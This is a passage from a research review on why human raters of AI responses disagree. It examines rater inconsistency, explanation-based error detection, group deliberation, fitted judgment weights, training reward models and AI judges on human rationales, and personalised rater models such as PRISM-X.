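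These differences between groups are small, and a difficult pair could cause both slow reading and disagreement. Having to reveal the text with a mouse may also have changed how people read. The records are therefore better for checking particular choices than for sorting raters into careful and careless ones.

After each choice, participants picked a reason from a list that included "more helpful" and "more accurate". The reason they picked had no clear association with whether they agreed with each other (p = 0.055), which is not surprising because two people can give the same reason for opposite choices. Asking for reasons after the choice may also have influenced them. Among participants who re-read anything, 74% finished with the response they went on to choose, so they may have remembered its strengths most clearly.

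### Raters without a settled preference

All of these explanations assume that raters have preferences, even if they apply them unevenly or miss something. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many ratings don't reflect a settled preference. They draw on a 1964 study of public opinion by the political scientist Philip Converse, who found that many people's answers to the same political question changed almost at random over time. These people seemed to have no opinion but answered anyway, and survey researchers call such answers *non-attitudes*.

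In other cases people have relevant views but haven't already formed a judgment, so they form one from whatever comes to mind. Ghafouri and colleagues call this a *constructed preference*. In PRISM, one participant scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and then 54. The answer could seem balanced on one occasion and evasive on another.

To see how common such changes are, they looked for near-identical exchanges that the same PRISM participant had rated more than once. The scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 pairs (20%). They also report that the typical participant was inconsistent in 56% of cases, which is hard to reconcile with the 20% unless a few consistent people supplied a large share of the pairs. The 20% is probably the better guide to the data as a whole.

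In 44 of the inconsistent cases, the request, the response and the AI model were identical. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of these (57%) as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement problems such as careless reading, and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. The 57% leaves out everyone who gave similar scores both times, so it does not mean that most ratings in PRISM are non-attitudes.

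The classification also depended on the content of the exchange. One participant rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers counted this as a non-attitude because a greeting gives people little to have a preference about. That is plausible, but PRISM participants usually rated several responses side by side. A plain greeting might score low next to a warmer one and high next to a rude one, even if the participant's preferences among greetings stayed the same.

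A second dataset, PluriHarms, contains people's ratings of how harmful various requests are. Ghafouri and colleagues used it to compare requests that they judged to have the same meaning but different wording. In 16.7% of these comparisons, a rater's two scores were more than 30 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person gave 100 to a request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a similar request in more technical language. This rater may have had no settled view, or may not have understood the technical version. A written reason could have shown which explanation was right.

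Removing inconsistent raters can change the verdict. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores that were 13 points higher on average, and leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of requests. The scale may explain some of this. Someone who rates nearly everything between 90 and 100 will rarely give two scores 15 points apart, so they will look consistent whether or not they read carefully. Filtering for consistency would then favor people who find nearly everything harmful.

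The retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* is a more direct test of choices, because its ten participants judged identical pairs without seeing their earlier answers. They favored the same response 68% of the time. The rate was 73.9% when they had originally called the response "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better". This difference is in the expected direction, but could be due to chance in such a small sample. Participants could also answer "about the same", so some of those who did not repeat their preference may have moved to a tie rather than reversing it.

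If there are no ties, a rater who picks their usual favorite 80% of the time will make the same choice on two occasions 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). Two raters with exactly the same tastes would also agree 68% of the time. If raters like these agreed on 60% of pairs, lasting differences between them could account for only eight of the 40 percentage points of disagreement. A developer who assumed that each rater always makes the same choice would attribute all 40 points to such differences.

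Raters' labels are similarly unstable in other language tasks. Xu and Jurgens cite a 2025 study by Abercrombie and colleagues, in which people contradicted their own earlier labels about 25% of the time across four tasks. Comparisons between raters are therefore difficult to interpret unless each rater labels some items twice.

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a rater who picks A on 75% of occasions has a weak preference for A, and that developers can reasonably train a model on it. But the same percentage could come from a rater who is torn between two considerations or from one who is reacting to the wording of the request. The reasons a rater gives on different occasions may help to distinguish these cases. A torn rater, for example, might praise an answer's balance one week and complain about its evasiveness the next. A single reason is much weaker evidence, since experiments on choice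 blindness show that people can defend even a choice they didn't make. Letting raters say that they have no preference would also help, because survey answers change markedly when people can reply "I don't know".

### Which evidence reveals which source

The sources can occur together, so one kind of evidence is seldom enough to separate them. Repeated items are a good place to start because they show how much of the disagreement comes from other sources.

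| Source of disagreement | Evidence that reveals it | What stated reasons add |
|---|---|---|
| Raters use the scoring scale differently | Different average scores for the same responses | Little, and the problem disappears when raters choose between two responses |
| Raters give cues different weights | Fitted weights that differ between raters over several sessions | Stated priorities suggest which cues to test, and offer a first guess about raters who have made few choices |
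| Raters respond to a quality that nobody measured | Repeated items on which raters make the same choices, although their fitted weights predict those choices poorly | Comments can name the missing quality |
| Raters understand a criterion differently | Attribute ratings that differ for the same response | Explanations can show what each rater means by a word such as "helpful" |
| Raters read the request differently | Lasting disagreement over particular requests among raters who usually agree | Raters can say directly what they think the user wanted |
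| A rater overlooks an error | Reading behavior that shows the rater skipped the passage, or a high rating for accuracy despite the error | A reason that repeats the false claim shows that the rater believed it |
| A rater's weights change between occasions | Repeated items, and several choices in each session | Reasons from both occasions can show that different considerations came to mind |
| A rater has no settled preference | Repeated items with unstable choices, and frequent use of a "no preference" option | Little, because people can give convincing reasons without a settled preference |

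## Can explanations and discussion separate mistakes from real differences of view?

Once a rater writes down a reason, other raters can check it and the rater can review it later. A rater who made a mistake may then withdraw the reason, while one with a different taste or a defensible reading of the request will probably stand by it. Researchers have tried to use this difference to separate mistakes from real differences of view, mostly in classification tasks with a short list of possible labels.

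### Asking raters to judge their own reasons

In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) used natural language inference, a task in which people decide whether a statement follows from a short text (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). They chose 500 items on which earlier raters had disagreed. Four raters gave each item one or more labels and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label, producing 1,933 explanations in all. At least a month later, the same raters saw all the explanations for each item, including their own, without names, and judged whether each explanation made sense for its label.

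A label counts as an error if nobody who gave it still accepts their own explanation for it, whatever the other raters think. In one example, raters compared a text saying that newspaper inserts might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each with the statement that they can cost as much as $5. Two raters chose neutral because the text gives only the lowest price. A third chose contradiction because the text gives the price in cents, not dollars, and the fourth chose entailment. In the second round, the third and fourth raters rejected their own explanations, so both of their labels count as errors. Contradiction counts as an error even though two of the other raters, including the one who had chosen entailment, accepted the explanation for it.

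| | First round | Labels that an author still accepted | Labels that most other raters accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different labels, over all items | 878 | 749 | 642 |
| Labels per item | 1.76 | 1.50 | 1.28 |
| Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

By this rule, 129 of the 878 labels (15%) were errors. Weber-Genzel and colleagues also report 188 items with errors, but 129 labels can't be spread over 188 items, so they probably counted every item on which a rater rejected one of their own explanations. Removing the errors left most of the variation in place, with an average of 1.5 labels per item. Agreement rose to 0.69, but deleting the labels that most other raters reject is bound to raise agreement.

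Authors and other raters often disagreed about which explanations were wrong. Of the 153 explanations for neutral that either the author or most of the other raters rejected, 92 still had their author's support. Those authors may have been stubborn, or they may have had a real difference of view. An author who sees three explanations for another label may also give in just because they are outnumbered.

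*From Ground Truth to Measurement* treats raters' explanations as a record of their reasoning while labeling, not a later rationalization. But people in the choice-blindness experiments promptly explained choices they had not made, so a rater may stand by a reason that did not determine the label.

Weber-Genzel and colleagues then tested ways to find the withdrawn labels without asking the raters who had chosen them. Each method ranked all 878 labels from most to least suspicious. A random order would put about 15 errors in the top 100. Ranking by the other raters' judgments of the explanations put 47 there, ranking by GPT-4's judgments of the explanations put 46, and ranking only by the number of raters who had chosen each label put 42. On a measure that covers the whole ranking, the best method used no explanations. It counted the raters who had chosen each label and broke ties by how readily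 a small language model learned that label in training.

The explanations therefore helped outsiders only slightly more than counting how many raters chose each label. The false alarms matter more for preference data. Of the 53 labels that other raters found suspicious but the raters who gave them defended, at least 42 came from items with more than one valid label. A developer who deleted the least popular labels as mistakes would have removed nearly as many real differences of view as actual mistakes.

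### Two raters with opposite labels

Researchers could apply the same procedure to AI responses. Suppose a user asks when the Eiffel Tower opened. Response A says 1889. Response B adds a paragraph of history but gives the year as 1899. Rater 1 picks A because B has the wrong year, while Rater 2 picks B because it is "accurate and more informative". A month later, both raters see both reasons. Rater 2 now notices the wrong year and rejects their own earlier reason, so the label "B is better" counts as an error.

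Now suppose B gives the right year. Rater 1 picks A because it answers the question and stops. Rater 2 picks B because the history makes the answer worth reading. A month later, both raters stand by their reasons, and each may accept that the other's makes sense too. Neither label is an error, so asking a third person to break the tie would only hide the difference in taste.

Raters can keep a preference after withdrawing the reason they gave for it, a complication that mostly doesn't arise with inference labels. In the first version, Rater 2 might withdraw the word "accurate" and still prefer B, because they enjoyed the history and don't much mind a wrong year. Developers who adopt this procedure should therefore ask raters to choose again as well as judge their reasons.

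### What later work did with the dataset

The 2025 Learning With Disagreements shared task, a competition for research teams, included the VariErr items but for a different problem. Teams had to predict the first-round labels, either as a distribution over the four raters or for each rater separately. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best system's error rate for individual raters was 0.124, compared with 0.345 for always guessing the most frequent label.

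The three leading systems in the individual task all used the raters' explanations. An explanation can reveal the label it was written to support, so this result is weak evidence that the systems captured any rater's point of view. The competition also did not test whether systems could recognize mistakes, because a team earned credit for predicting a label even if the rater later withdrew it. Because the same four raters appeared in the training and test data, the results don't show how well the systems would predict a new rater's labels.

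One team had a language model write 128 explanations for each item, then grouped those with the same meaning. The team used the spread across groups as a sign of ambiguity and tied for first place in predicting the distribution of labels. A developer could try this before recruiting raters to find requests that need clarifying.

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* comes closer to the original purpose. It uses both rounds of VariErr to estimate how difficult each item is and how the raters consistently differ.

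### Which disagreements discussion resolves

Nobody in VariErr could answer an objection, but Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018) let people argue in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*. The researchers recruited 316 crowdworkers for two tasks. In one, workers decided whether product reviews were sarcastic. In the other, they decided whether a sentence stated that a person had lived or died in a certain place, a relation for which official guidelines exist.

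After labeling alone, workers joined groups of three in which one person disagreed with the other two. They explained their labels in two rounds of text chat, using invented names. Each worker then gave a final answer without seeing the others', and could choose "irresolvable" instead of a label. A case counted as resolved only if everyone in the group chose the same final label. Some members dropped out, which left 206 groups of three and 102 pairs.

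Groups were less likely to agree when their members described the case as subjective, the category as poorly defined or the evidence as contradictory. If everyone in a group called the case subjective, the estimated odds of resolving it were about a ninth of those in an otherwise similar group where nobody did. For poor definitions and contradictory evidence, the odds were a little under a quarter. These figures can't be read as predictions, because workers gave the descriptions after the discussion and some may have called a case subjective because they had just failed to agree.

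The type of task made no clear difference, although judging sarcasm is more subjective than judging places. Workers' comments suggest that the instructions mattered. People judging places said they could settle an argument by returning to the definition, while people judging sarcasm complained that they had no definition. After discussion, 43% of workers on the sarcasm task blamed a vague definition, compared with 28% on the place task. Developers can therefore use discussion to find which guideline to rewrite, even when the labels don't change.

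Schaekermann and colleagues also checked accuracy on 25 sentences about places with known answers. Workers were more accurate after discussion than before it, and more accurate than both 26 workers who learned that others disagreed but could not discuss the case and 24 who only reconsidered. Neither of these smaller groups improved detectably, so the improvement seems to have come from the arguments rather than from a second look. But the calculation left out everyone who answered "irresolvable", so accuracy may have risen partly because the least certain people dropped out of it.

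### Correction or conformity

A dissenter may change their label because they have seen a mistake or because they are tired of arguing. The payment in this experiment could have encouraged dissenters to give in. Workers earned an extra 50 cents when the whole group gave the expert answer, so a lone dissenter could cost everyone the bonus.

Schaekermann and colleagues looked for conformity in the groups that began with two people against one. About half of these groups moved to the majority's label, which the researchers took as evidence that the procedure discouraged blind agreement. The test is too weak to show this, because the other half combines groups that stayed divided with groups that moved to the minority's label. Suppose 68 of the 136 groups in the test had moved to the majority, 60 had stayed divided and only 8 had moved to the minority. The majority would have won nearly nine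 in ten of the resolved cases, but the result would still have been an even split.

A better test would use cases with known answers and compare how often dissenters switch to the majority's answer when it is right and when it is wrong. If they switch 60% of the time when the majority is right and 10% when it is wrong, the arguments are correcting mistakes. If the figures are 60% and 55%, most of the switching is conformity.

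In the same experiment, groups agreed more often when one member wrote much more than the others, possibly because a confident person wore the rest down. But on the cases with known answers, these lopsided groups were also more often right when they agreed, perhaps because the person who had noticed the decisive detail had the most to write. Agreement was more often wrong when members said that the case needed expertise. Raters without medical training could likewise talk each other into accepting a false medical answer.

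An earlier system called MicroTalk did not use a group. A worker saw a written argument for the opposite answer and decided alone whether to change their own. Schaekermann and colleagues report that it produced more accurate labels than independent work for the same budget. A worker who sees only one argument has no majority to follow, although a well-written argument for the wrong answer could still persuade them. Neither study directly compared this arrangement with the group one.

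When raters disagree about taste, accuracy can't show whether someone has merely conformed. Hammond's two-person experiments suggest another test. Participants agreed on a joint answer, then privately revised their own judgments. Someone who accepts the joint answer but privately returns to their old one has compromised without changing their mind. For AI responses, developers could also wait a week and show the raters new pairs that raise the same issue. A rater who has really come to prefer short answers should choose them there too.

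### Showing raters the weights behind their disagreement

People can argue for a long time about one case without discovering that they weight the criteria differently. *Cognitive feedback* shows them the weights that a regression has fitted to their judgments, often in a chart beside their colleagues' weights. Asking people to describe their weights to each other would take less work but be less reliable. Doherty and colleagues report an unpublished comparison from a 1978 study in which university staff set salaries for hypothetical colleagues. For all 40 people who stated their weights, the fitted weights predicted new judgments better than the stated ones did.

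The evidence that such feedback improves judgment comes mainly from tasks with correct answers. A 1989 review by Balzer, Doherty and O'Connor divided this feedback into information about the task (how the cues relate to the right answer), about the person (how they use the cues) and about how well the two match. It concluded that the task information seemed to produce the improvement.

Balzer, Sulsky and colleagues (1992), in *Task information, cognitive information, or functional validity information*, tested the effect of feedback on 133 students who predicted how many games baseball teams would win. A week later, the students received one of four combinations of feedback or none, and predicted again. Those who learned how the cues related to winning did better than those who received no feedback. Seeing only the weights they had given the cues did not improve students' predictions compared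 with no feedback, and adding those weights to information about how the cues related to winning brought no further gain. With about 27 students in each condition, the experiment could have missed a small benefit from seeing the weights.

This is discouraging for preference data, which often has no right answer to relate the cues to, so developers can offer only the component that did not help. But the students were trying to predict better, whereas raters who disagree need to find out where they differ. Seeing each other's weights may help them do that, even if it makes nobody more accurate.

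The practical evidence comes from projects like the one that led US truck-safety investigators to a single formula for fines. As Doherty and colleagues describe such projects, people judge a set of cases alone, see the weights fitted to their judgments and discuss how they differ. The group then proposes a shared policy, and its members judge new cases, seeing what the policy would have predicted for each one. They repeat the process until their judgments and the predictions converge. In a 1994 laboratory study by Reagan-Cirincione, small groups using this technique outperformed their most capable member, which groups seldom do. The technique combined feedback with a trained facilitator and computer support, so the result can't be attributed to the feedback alone.

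Agreement is the wrong goal when the differences are legitimate, and it can also be insincere. Schaekermann and colleagues mention a study by Liu and colleagues in which software highlighted people's disagreements on several criteria. Some participants then moved toward agreement because they were convinced, while others did so to appease their colleagues.

A safer use is to show raters their fitted weights and let them accept or disown them. The rater in the earlier example claimed to put accuracy first, but their fitted weights put length first. If the rater sees the chart and says that long answers really are better, the labels can stand. If the rater is dismayed, about three in ten of their labels are in doubt, because the stated and fitted weights favor different responses on that share of pairs. The rater should judge those pairs again before anyone changes the labels, since fitted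 weights can mislead too.

### Separating facts from values: the Denver bullet

Some disagreements combine a dispute about facts with a dispute about what matters. In 1974 the Denver police wanted to replace their standard ammunition with hollow-point bullets, which expand on impact. They argued that the new bullets would stop an attacker more reliably. Opponents objected that the bullets would cause terrible injuries. Experts on each side argued for or against a bullet as a whole, and so mixed ballistics with their own views about policing.

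Hammond and Leonard Adelman describe in *Science, Values, and Human Judgment* (1976) how researchers divided the question of which bullet the police should use into two parts. City officials and members of the public judged hypothetical bullets that varied in stopping power, severity of injury and danger to bystanders. The researchers used these judgments to estimate how much weight each person gave to each quality. Ballistics and medical experts then rated 80 real bullets on the same three qualities, without saying which one the police should use.

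The experts' ratings showed that a bullet could have more stopping power without causing worse injuries, although people arguing in public had treated the two as almost the same thing. People weighted the three qualities differently, so the researchers gave each equal weight and combined these weights with the experts' ratings. They found a bullet that had more stopping power than the standard one and was no more likely to cause serious injury, and the city council accepted it.

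The same division can show whether two raters disagree about a fact. Suppose response A is long and response B is short. On a scale from 0 to 10, everyone scores A at 3 for brevity and B at 8. Everyone also scores B's accuracy at 5, but the raters disagree about A's accuracy, which an expert then scores at 9.

| Rater | Weights (accuracy, brevity) | Own rating of A's accuracy | Choice with own rating | Choice with expert's rating |
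|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7, 0.3 | 9 | A (7.2 to 5.9) | A (7.2 to 5.9) |
| 2 | 0.7, 0.3 | 4 | B (5.9 to 3.7) | A (7.2 to 5.9) |
| 3 | 0.4, 0.6 | 4 | B (6.8 to 3.4) | B (6.8 to 5.4) |

Raters 2 and 3 made the same choice and the same factual mistake. Once the mistake is corrected, Rater 2 agrees with Rater 1, but Rater 3 keeps the same choice because they care more about brevity. A developer who changed both labels would be overriding Rater 3's actual preference.

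Denver was a favorable case, partly because the list happened to contain a bullet both sides could accept. The researchers did not settle how to weigh an attacker's injuries against an officer's safety. They gave the qualities equal weight, which was itself a value judgment. The method also needs qualities that experts can rate without relying on their own values. Experts can realistically do this for the accuracy of a date, but hardly for whether an answer is "helpful".

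### Choosing a repair

The earlier diagnostic table lists evidence about where disagreement comes from. How raters respond to each other's reasons helps determine what to change.

| What happens | Repair | Check before making it |
|---|---|---|
| A rater withdraws a factual claim and changes their choice | Correct that rater's label | Verify the fact, since the group may have persuaded the rater of something false |
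| Raters agree once someone defines a criterion | Rewrite the guideline and collect new labels for the pairs it affects | Make sure the definition clarifies the question and does not merely impose one side's preference |
| Raters had different readings of the request | Add the missing context and ask again, or record a label for each reading | Ask the user what they meant, if possible |
| Each rater stands by a reason that fits the response | Keep both verdicts | Repeat the choice later to see whether the preferences last |
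| A rater changes the label but not their view | Keep the original label | Ask for the final choice in private |

Correcting a label requires the strongest evidence, because it replaces the rater's original choice. Peer rejection alone is not enough, since some annotators in VariErr defended labels that their peers rejected. A withdrawn reason is not enough either, unless the rater also chooses differently. Storing the original choice beside the new one is safer, because developers can then train on either.

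Rewriting a guideline affects far more labels than correcting a single label does. If the new guideline says that shorter answers are better, raters will agree more often about length, but the data will no longer show that some users like long answers. A developer who wants to serve users with different preferences should therefore use definitions only to clear up misunderstandings.

Changing the request also has a drawback. Real users write ambiguous requests, and a dataset with none of them would not teach a model to handle them. For "Pretend you are a postgresql server", developers may do better to keep both readings, or to add a response that asks which one the user meant.

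### What changes with open-ended responses

None of these experiments had people compare full AI responses. An inference label depends on one short text, and a rater can usually defend it in a sentence. A preference between two long answers may depend on a dozen qualities, with only one or two mentioned in the written reason. It is therefore uncertain how often raters would withdraw such a reason, or whether they would then change their choice. The 15% error rate in VariErr cannot be used to estimate this, because Weber-Genzel and colleagues chose items that had already caused disagreement and used raters with linguistic training.

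Discussion might also create the preferences it is meant to uncover. Someone who had no view about bullet points may form one while defending a choice, then apply it to later pairs. If the task has known answers, researchers can check whether the rater's choices became more accurate. For a poem or a piece of advice, they could only compare the new choices with those of raters who hadn't discussed theirs, and with what users prefer in ordinary use.

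Both procedures also take a lot of time. Each VariErr rater spent about 26 hours on the first round and 15 on the second, or about 20 minutes per item for all four raters combined. At that rate, the roughly 3,900 diverging pairs in MultiPref would take about 1,300 hours, and AI responses take longer to read than inference items. In the deliberation experiment, workers had to return at set hours, and 22% did not complete all four stages. Developers could save time by first having raters repeat their choices on the diverging pairs, then asking for explanations and discussion only where the disagreement persists.

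## Do stated reasons improve reward models and models of individual raters?

Having raters review and debate each other's reasons takes many hours. Adding the reasons to the training data and letting a model learn from them would take much less time. The model might learn something that holds for everyone, such as that a wrong date makes an answer worse. It might also learn what one particular rater wants, which would help it predict where raters will disagree.

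To show that reasons help with disagreement, researchers would have to add each rater's own reasons to a strong model trained on everyone's choices, and then predict the same raters' new choices more accurately than the model does without them. Most studies run easier tests that use reasons written by an AI model, predict a merged verdict instead of individual choices, or replace the raters with simulated users.

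### Putting a reason into the training objective

Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, add reasons to direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a language model on preference data without a separate reward model. DPO calculates a response's score from the language model itself:

score = β × log(probability of the response now / its probability before training)

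A response scores higher the more training has raised its probability, and β sets the scale. The Bradley–Terry formula turns the gap between two scores into the probability of the rater's choice. Just and colleagues then add a term for the *rationale*, a text explaining the choice:

loss = −log P(choice) − γ × log P(rationale, given the request and the choice)

Training lowers the loss, which makes both the recorded choice and its explanation more probable under the model. The weight γ sets how much the explanation counts, and setting it to zero gives ordinary DPO.

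The extra term can help because a rationale singles out some of the chosen answer's qualities, while a choice alone doesn't show which ones mattered. For example, when the rationales mentioned conciseness, the trained model wrote much shorter responses than a model trained with ordinary DPO. Just and colleagues report that training with rationales reached the same performance with as little as a third of the data. With equal data, it raised the win rate against the original model by 8 to 9%.

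We can learn little from these gains about whether raters know their own reasons, because AI models wrote the rationales. Each model was given the request, the two responses and the verdict, but no other information about the rater. If a rater chose an answer for its length, the model could still write that the answer was more accurate. Its rationales add general knowledge about what makes answers good, which may be very useful in training, but they cannot add information about why this rater chose that answer.

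Balepur, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Whose Boat Does it Float?*, show that many explanations can fit one choice. For example, someone who asks what to eat tonight may prefer "Pizza!" to "Go eat steak" because they want a vegetarian option, like enthusiasm, or like short answers. The researchers had AI models describe a user who would prefer the chosen response in a pair, and another who would prefer the rejected one. When the best open model, Llama 3.1 405B, wrote the descriptions, GPT-4o could tell from 91% of them which response the user was supposed to prefer. Human readers found the users who preferred rejected responses just as plausible, though less common. AI models can therefore supply a convincing reason for either choice, much as people did in the choice-blindness experiments.

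The descriptions were still useful. Balepur and colleagues trained a smaller model to write responses to fit them, and eight people tested it with 144 descriptions of their own. They found that it met the described needs better than a model trained with ordinary DPO. The test shows that a model can learn to act on stated needs, but nobody checked whether those needs explained the eight people's own choices. Balepur and colleagues also found that AI models were worst at inferring why a memory aid had helped someone learn a word. They suggest that researchers may need to ask people directly in such specialised areas.

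A reason can also change the recorded preference instead of adding a term to the loss. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) does this for AI agents by combining people's choices and safety justifications into a single label, then training the reward model on that label.

### Training AI judges on human justifications

Several teams have used the justifications that people wrote for HelpSteer3 to train *generative reward models*, which are AI judges that write out their reasons before giving a verdict. Developers usually reward such a judge only for reaching the same verdict as the raters. But with only two possible verdicts, a judge can often be right by luck or by following a cue such as response length.

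Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how often judges give the same reasons as people in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*. They had GPT-5 split each human justification into separate points. A judge then listed five reasons for its verdict, and another AI model matched them to the human points, using each reason at most once. The judge's score is the share of human points that its reasons matched.

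In one case, a user wanted advertisements of up to 100 characters for a game called Tips. The human justification made four points, including that response A left out the game's name and exceeded the limit, and that response B left out the idea of playing in advance. Like the human, OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini preferred B, but o3 gave three of the four points, while o3-mini gave none and instead cited B's emojis and its claim to be under 100 characters.

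Even the best of 19 models recovered only about 40% of the human points. Two people who agree on a verdict may also give different reasons, so the missing points don't show that the model's reasoning was wrong. The comparison between training methods is more informative. Wang, Liu and colleagues trained one judge on verdicts alone and another with a reward that multiplied a score for the correct verdict by a score for how well its reasons matched the human ones.

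| Training | Human points recovered, HelpSteer3 | Human points recovered, creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 24% |
| Verdicts only | 21% | 17% |
| Verdicts and human reasons | 37% | 25% |

Training on verdicts alone made the judge's reasons less like people's. The share of its reasons that praised one response without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. When human reasons were part of the reward, that share fell to almost zero. Human reasons also raised the judge's average accuracy on two benchmarks from 80.3% to 84.6%, and a smaller judge's from 76.8% to 82.9%. The benchmarks cover areas such as mathematics, code and safety, so the gain shows that human reasons can train a judge to check answers more carefully, but not that the judge modeled the HelpSteer3 raters any better.

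*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer by testing on new HelpSteer3 pairs. Its judge receives no reward for a wrong verdict and a reward of 1 for a correct one, plus a bonus if its main arguments overlap enough with the human ones. A judge with 7 billion parameters agreed with the recorded verdict on 71.3% of pairs when trained without the bonus and 73.8% with it. Accuracy also rose on six other tests, by 0.4 to 3.2 percentage points, with the smallest gain on LitBench, a test of creative writing.

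The improved judge was still weaker than an ordinary reward model of about the same size, which gives scores without reasons and reached 80.1% on HelpSteer3 in the same comparison. A larger judge trained with human reasons reached 83.2%, but the comparison with and without the bonus used the smaller judge, so it is unclear how much of the larger judge's accuracy came from the reasons.

When only some pairs had human reasons, Wang, Wang and colleagues found that giving the bonus for those pairs and rewarding verdicts alone for the rest worked worse than ignoring the reasons altogether. They think the two kinds of reward conflicted. They solved this by training another model to predict the bonus for pairs without human reasons, and by updating that model as the judge's writing changed.

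These methods also remove much of what divides raters. The most contested pairs had already been removed from HelpSteer3. GPT-5 then removed general subjective statements from the justifications, so a comment such as "I just enjoyed this one more" would not count as a reason. For the creative-writing test, Wang, Liu and colleagues had three people rate each of 350 examples and kept only the 207 on which the raters agreed.

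*RightDiff* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) goes further by training a judge to list the differences between two responses, sort them into material and immaterial ones, and derive its criteria from the material ones. The AI model that wrote the training examples could not see the responses while writing the criteria, which made it harder to choose criteria to fit a response it already preferred. The judge treats differences in length and formatting as immaterial unless the user asked for a specific length or format. This may be sensible for catching errors, and the judge did well on a benchmark that tests whether style can sway a verdict. But verbosity was the most common cause of disagreement that Zhang and colleagues found in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and a judge that treats length as irrelevant cannot represent the tastes of people who disagree about it.

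### Models that let raters differ

A *pluralistic rater model* predicts how different people judge, rather than a single combined verdict. Researchers have tried several designs, each of which could use a stated reason at a different point.

| Design | What goes in | What comes out | Where a stated reason could enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution of rewards | A request and a response | A range of scores | As an explanation of what separates the high scores from the low ones |
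| Learned vector for each rater | A request and the rater's identity | A response suited to that rater | As a first guess at the vector of a new rater |
| Shared dimensions with personal weights | Qualities of the responses and the rater's choices | The rater's weight for each quality, and predicted choices | As names for the dimensions, or as starting values for the weights |
| Written profile | A request and a description of the rater | A response or a predicted choice | As part of the profile |

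A distribution of rewards can distinguish a response that everyone finds acceptable from one that half the raters love and half dislike. Suppose every rater gives a plain answer 3 out of 5, while a joking answer gets 5 from half of them and 1 from the rest. A standard reward model would learn a score of 3 for both. Zhang and colleagues trained a model to predict the spread of scores as well, and its AUC for identifying pairs that divide raters was 0.16 higher than that of standard reward models.

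This design does not show who would like the joke or why. It may be most useful for deciding where to collect reasons, since asking every rater to explain every choice is expensive. Zhang and colleagues also used it to find unfair benchmark questions, where an AI judge had penalised models for refusing unsafe requests or asking for clarification even though people disagree about such responses.

A learned vector describes a rater by a list of numbers that training adjusts to fit the rater's choices. In the version that Kirk and colleagues used, raters share a set of components and each person has their own weights for combining them:

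vector for rater i = wᵢ₁V₁ + wᵢ₂V₂ + … + wᵢₖVₖ

Because everyone shares the components V, the model has to learn only a few weights w for each new person. That person's vector goes before the user's message and acts like ten extra, meaningless words. During training, the model also learns a generic vector for people it knows nothing about. Nobody can read the components, so a rater cannot look at their own vector and object that it is wrong. To use stated reasons, a developer would need another model to translate them into weights.

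Named dimensions avoid this problem. In *The Reader is the Metric*, Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) measured 17 features of short stories, including readability, variety of vocabulary and changes of mood, and fitted a separate model to each of 101 readers, much as in policy capturing. The readers fell into two broad groups. One, mostly lay readers, gave more weight to readability and rich language, and the other, mostly experts, gave more weight to themes and emotional development. But lay readers and experts had judged different collections of stories, so the stories could explain some of the difference. Models that included interactions between features predicted choices better than a weighted sum did. The study did not use readers' reasons, which could have shown whether the 17 features left out anything important.

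A written profile can include a rater's stated reasons directly. In 2025, Sorensen and colleagues proposed *value profiles*, which describe a rater in ordinary language so that a general AI model can predict the rater's judgments. The rater can read the profile and correct it. But a short description may leave out what decides a particular choice, or the AI model may fail to apply it correctly.

### Testing personal models on the people behind them

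Researchers usually test personal models on simulated users, which are AI models playing the part of people. For PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues instead invited PRISM participants back after two years, and 530 people from 52 countries took part. Each person talked to four models side by side, without knowing which was which:

- a generic model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters
- the same model after training on the pooled PRISM ratings
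- the same model after training on those ratings with a learned vector for each participant
- a model that received information about the participant in its prompt, either demographic details alone or with a profile.

GPT-4o wrote the profiles by summarising each participant's demographic details, stated preferences, earlier conversations and ratings. Participants first chose the best of four opening responses, then continued talking to all four models and rated them from 0 to 100.

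| Model | Chosen after the first response | Rating compared with the generic model |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with personal vectors | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Trained on pooled ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Generic | 22.0% | 0 |
| Personal information in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Most of the improvement came from training on other people's ratings. Personal vectors added only 1.5 points out of 100 to the final ratings, and their advantage in the first choice was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. This small margin is consistent with the PRISM analysis by Chen, Zheng and Zhu, in which personal information hardly improved predictions of which response someone would rate higher.

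The model with personal information in its prompt did worse than the generic one, but much of its disadvantage is explained by its responses being the shortest, so this is not a clean test of stated preferences. The profiles seem to have done better than demographic details alone, with average ratings of 59 and 52. But the generic model also scored about 59, so the profiles, which included people's own statements, brought no clear benefit. The experiment did not include a model with both personal training and a profile, which would have shown whether statements add anything to ratings.

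When Kirk and colleagues showed participants the descriptions of an ideal AI model they had written in 2023, 92.0% agreed that their description still reflected their preferences. Many had far more experience by then, as the share who used AI models daily had risen from 5.3% to 32.3%. Nearly half edited their description when given the option, but mostly in small ways. This suggests that stated priorities can last for years, but it is weaker evidence that they are accurate. People tend to accept a sensible statement they are told is their own, and the descriptions may have been general enough to remain true whatever people chose.

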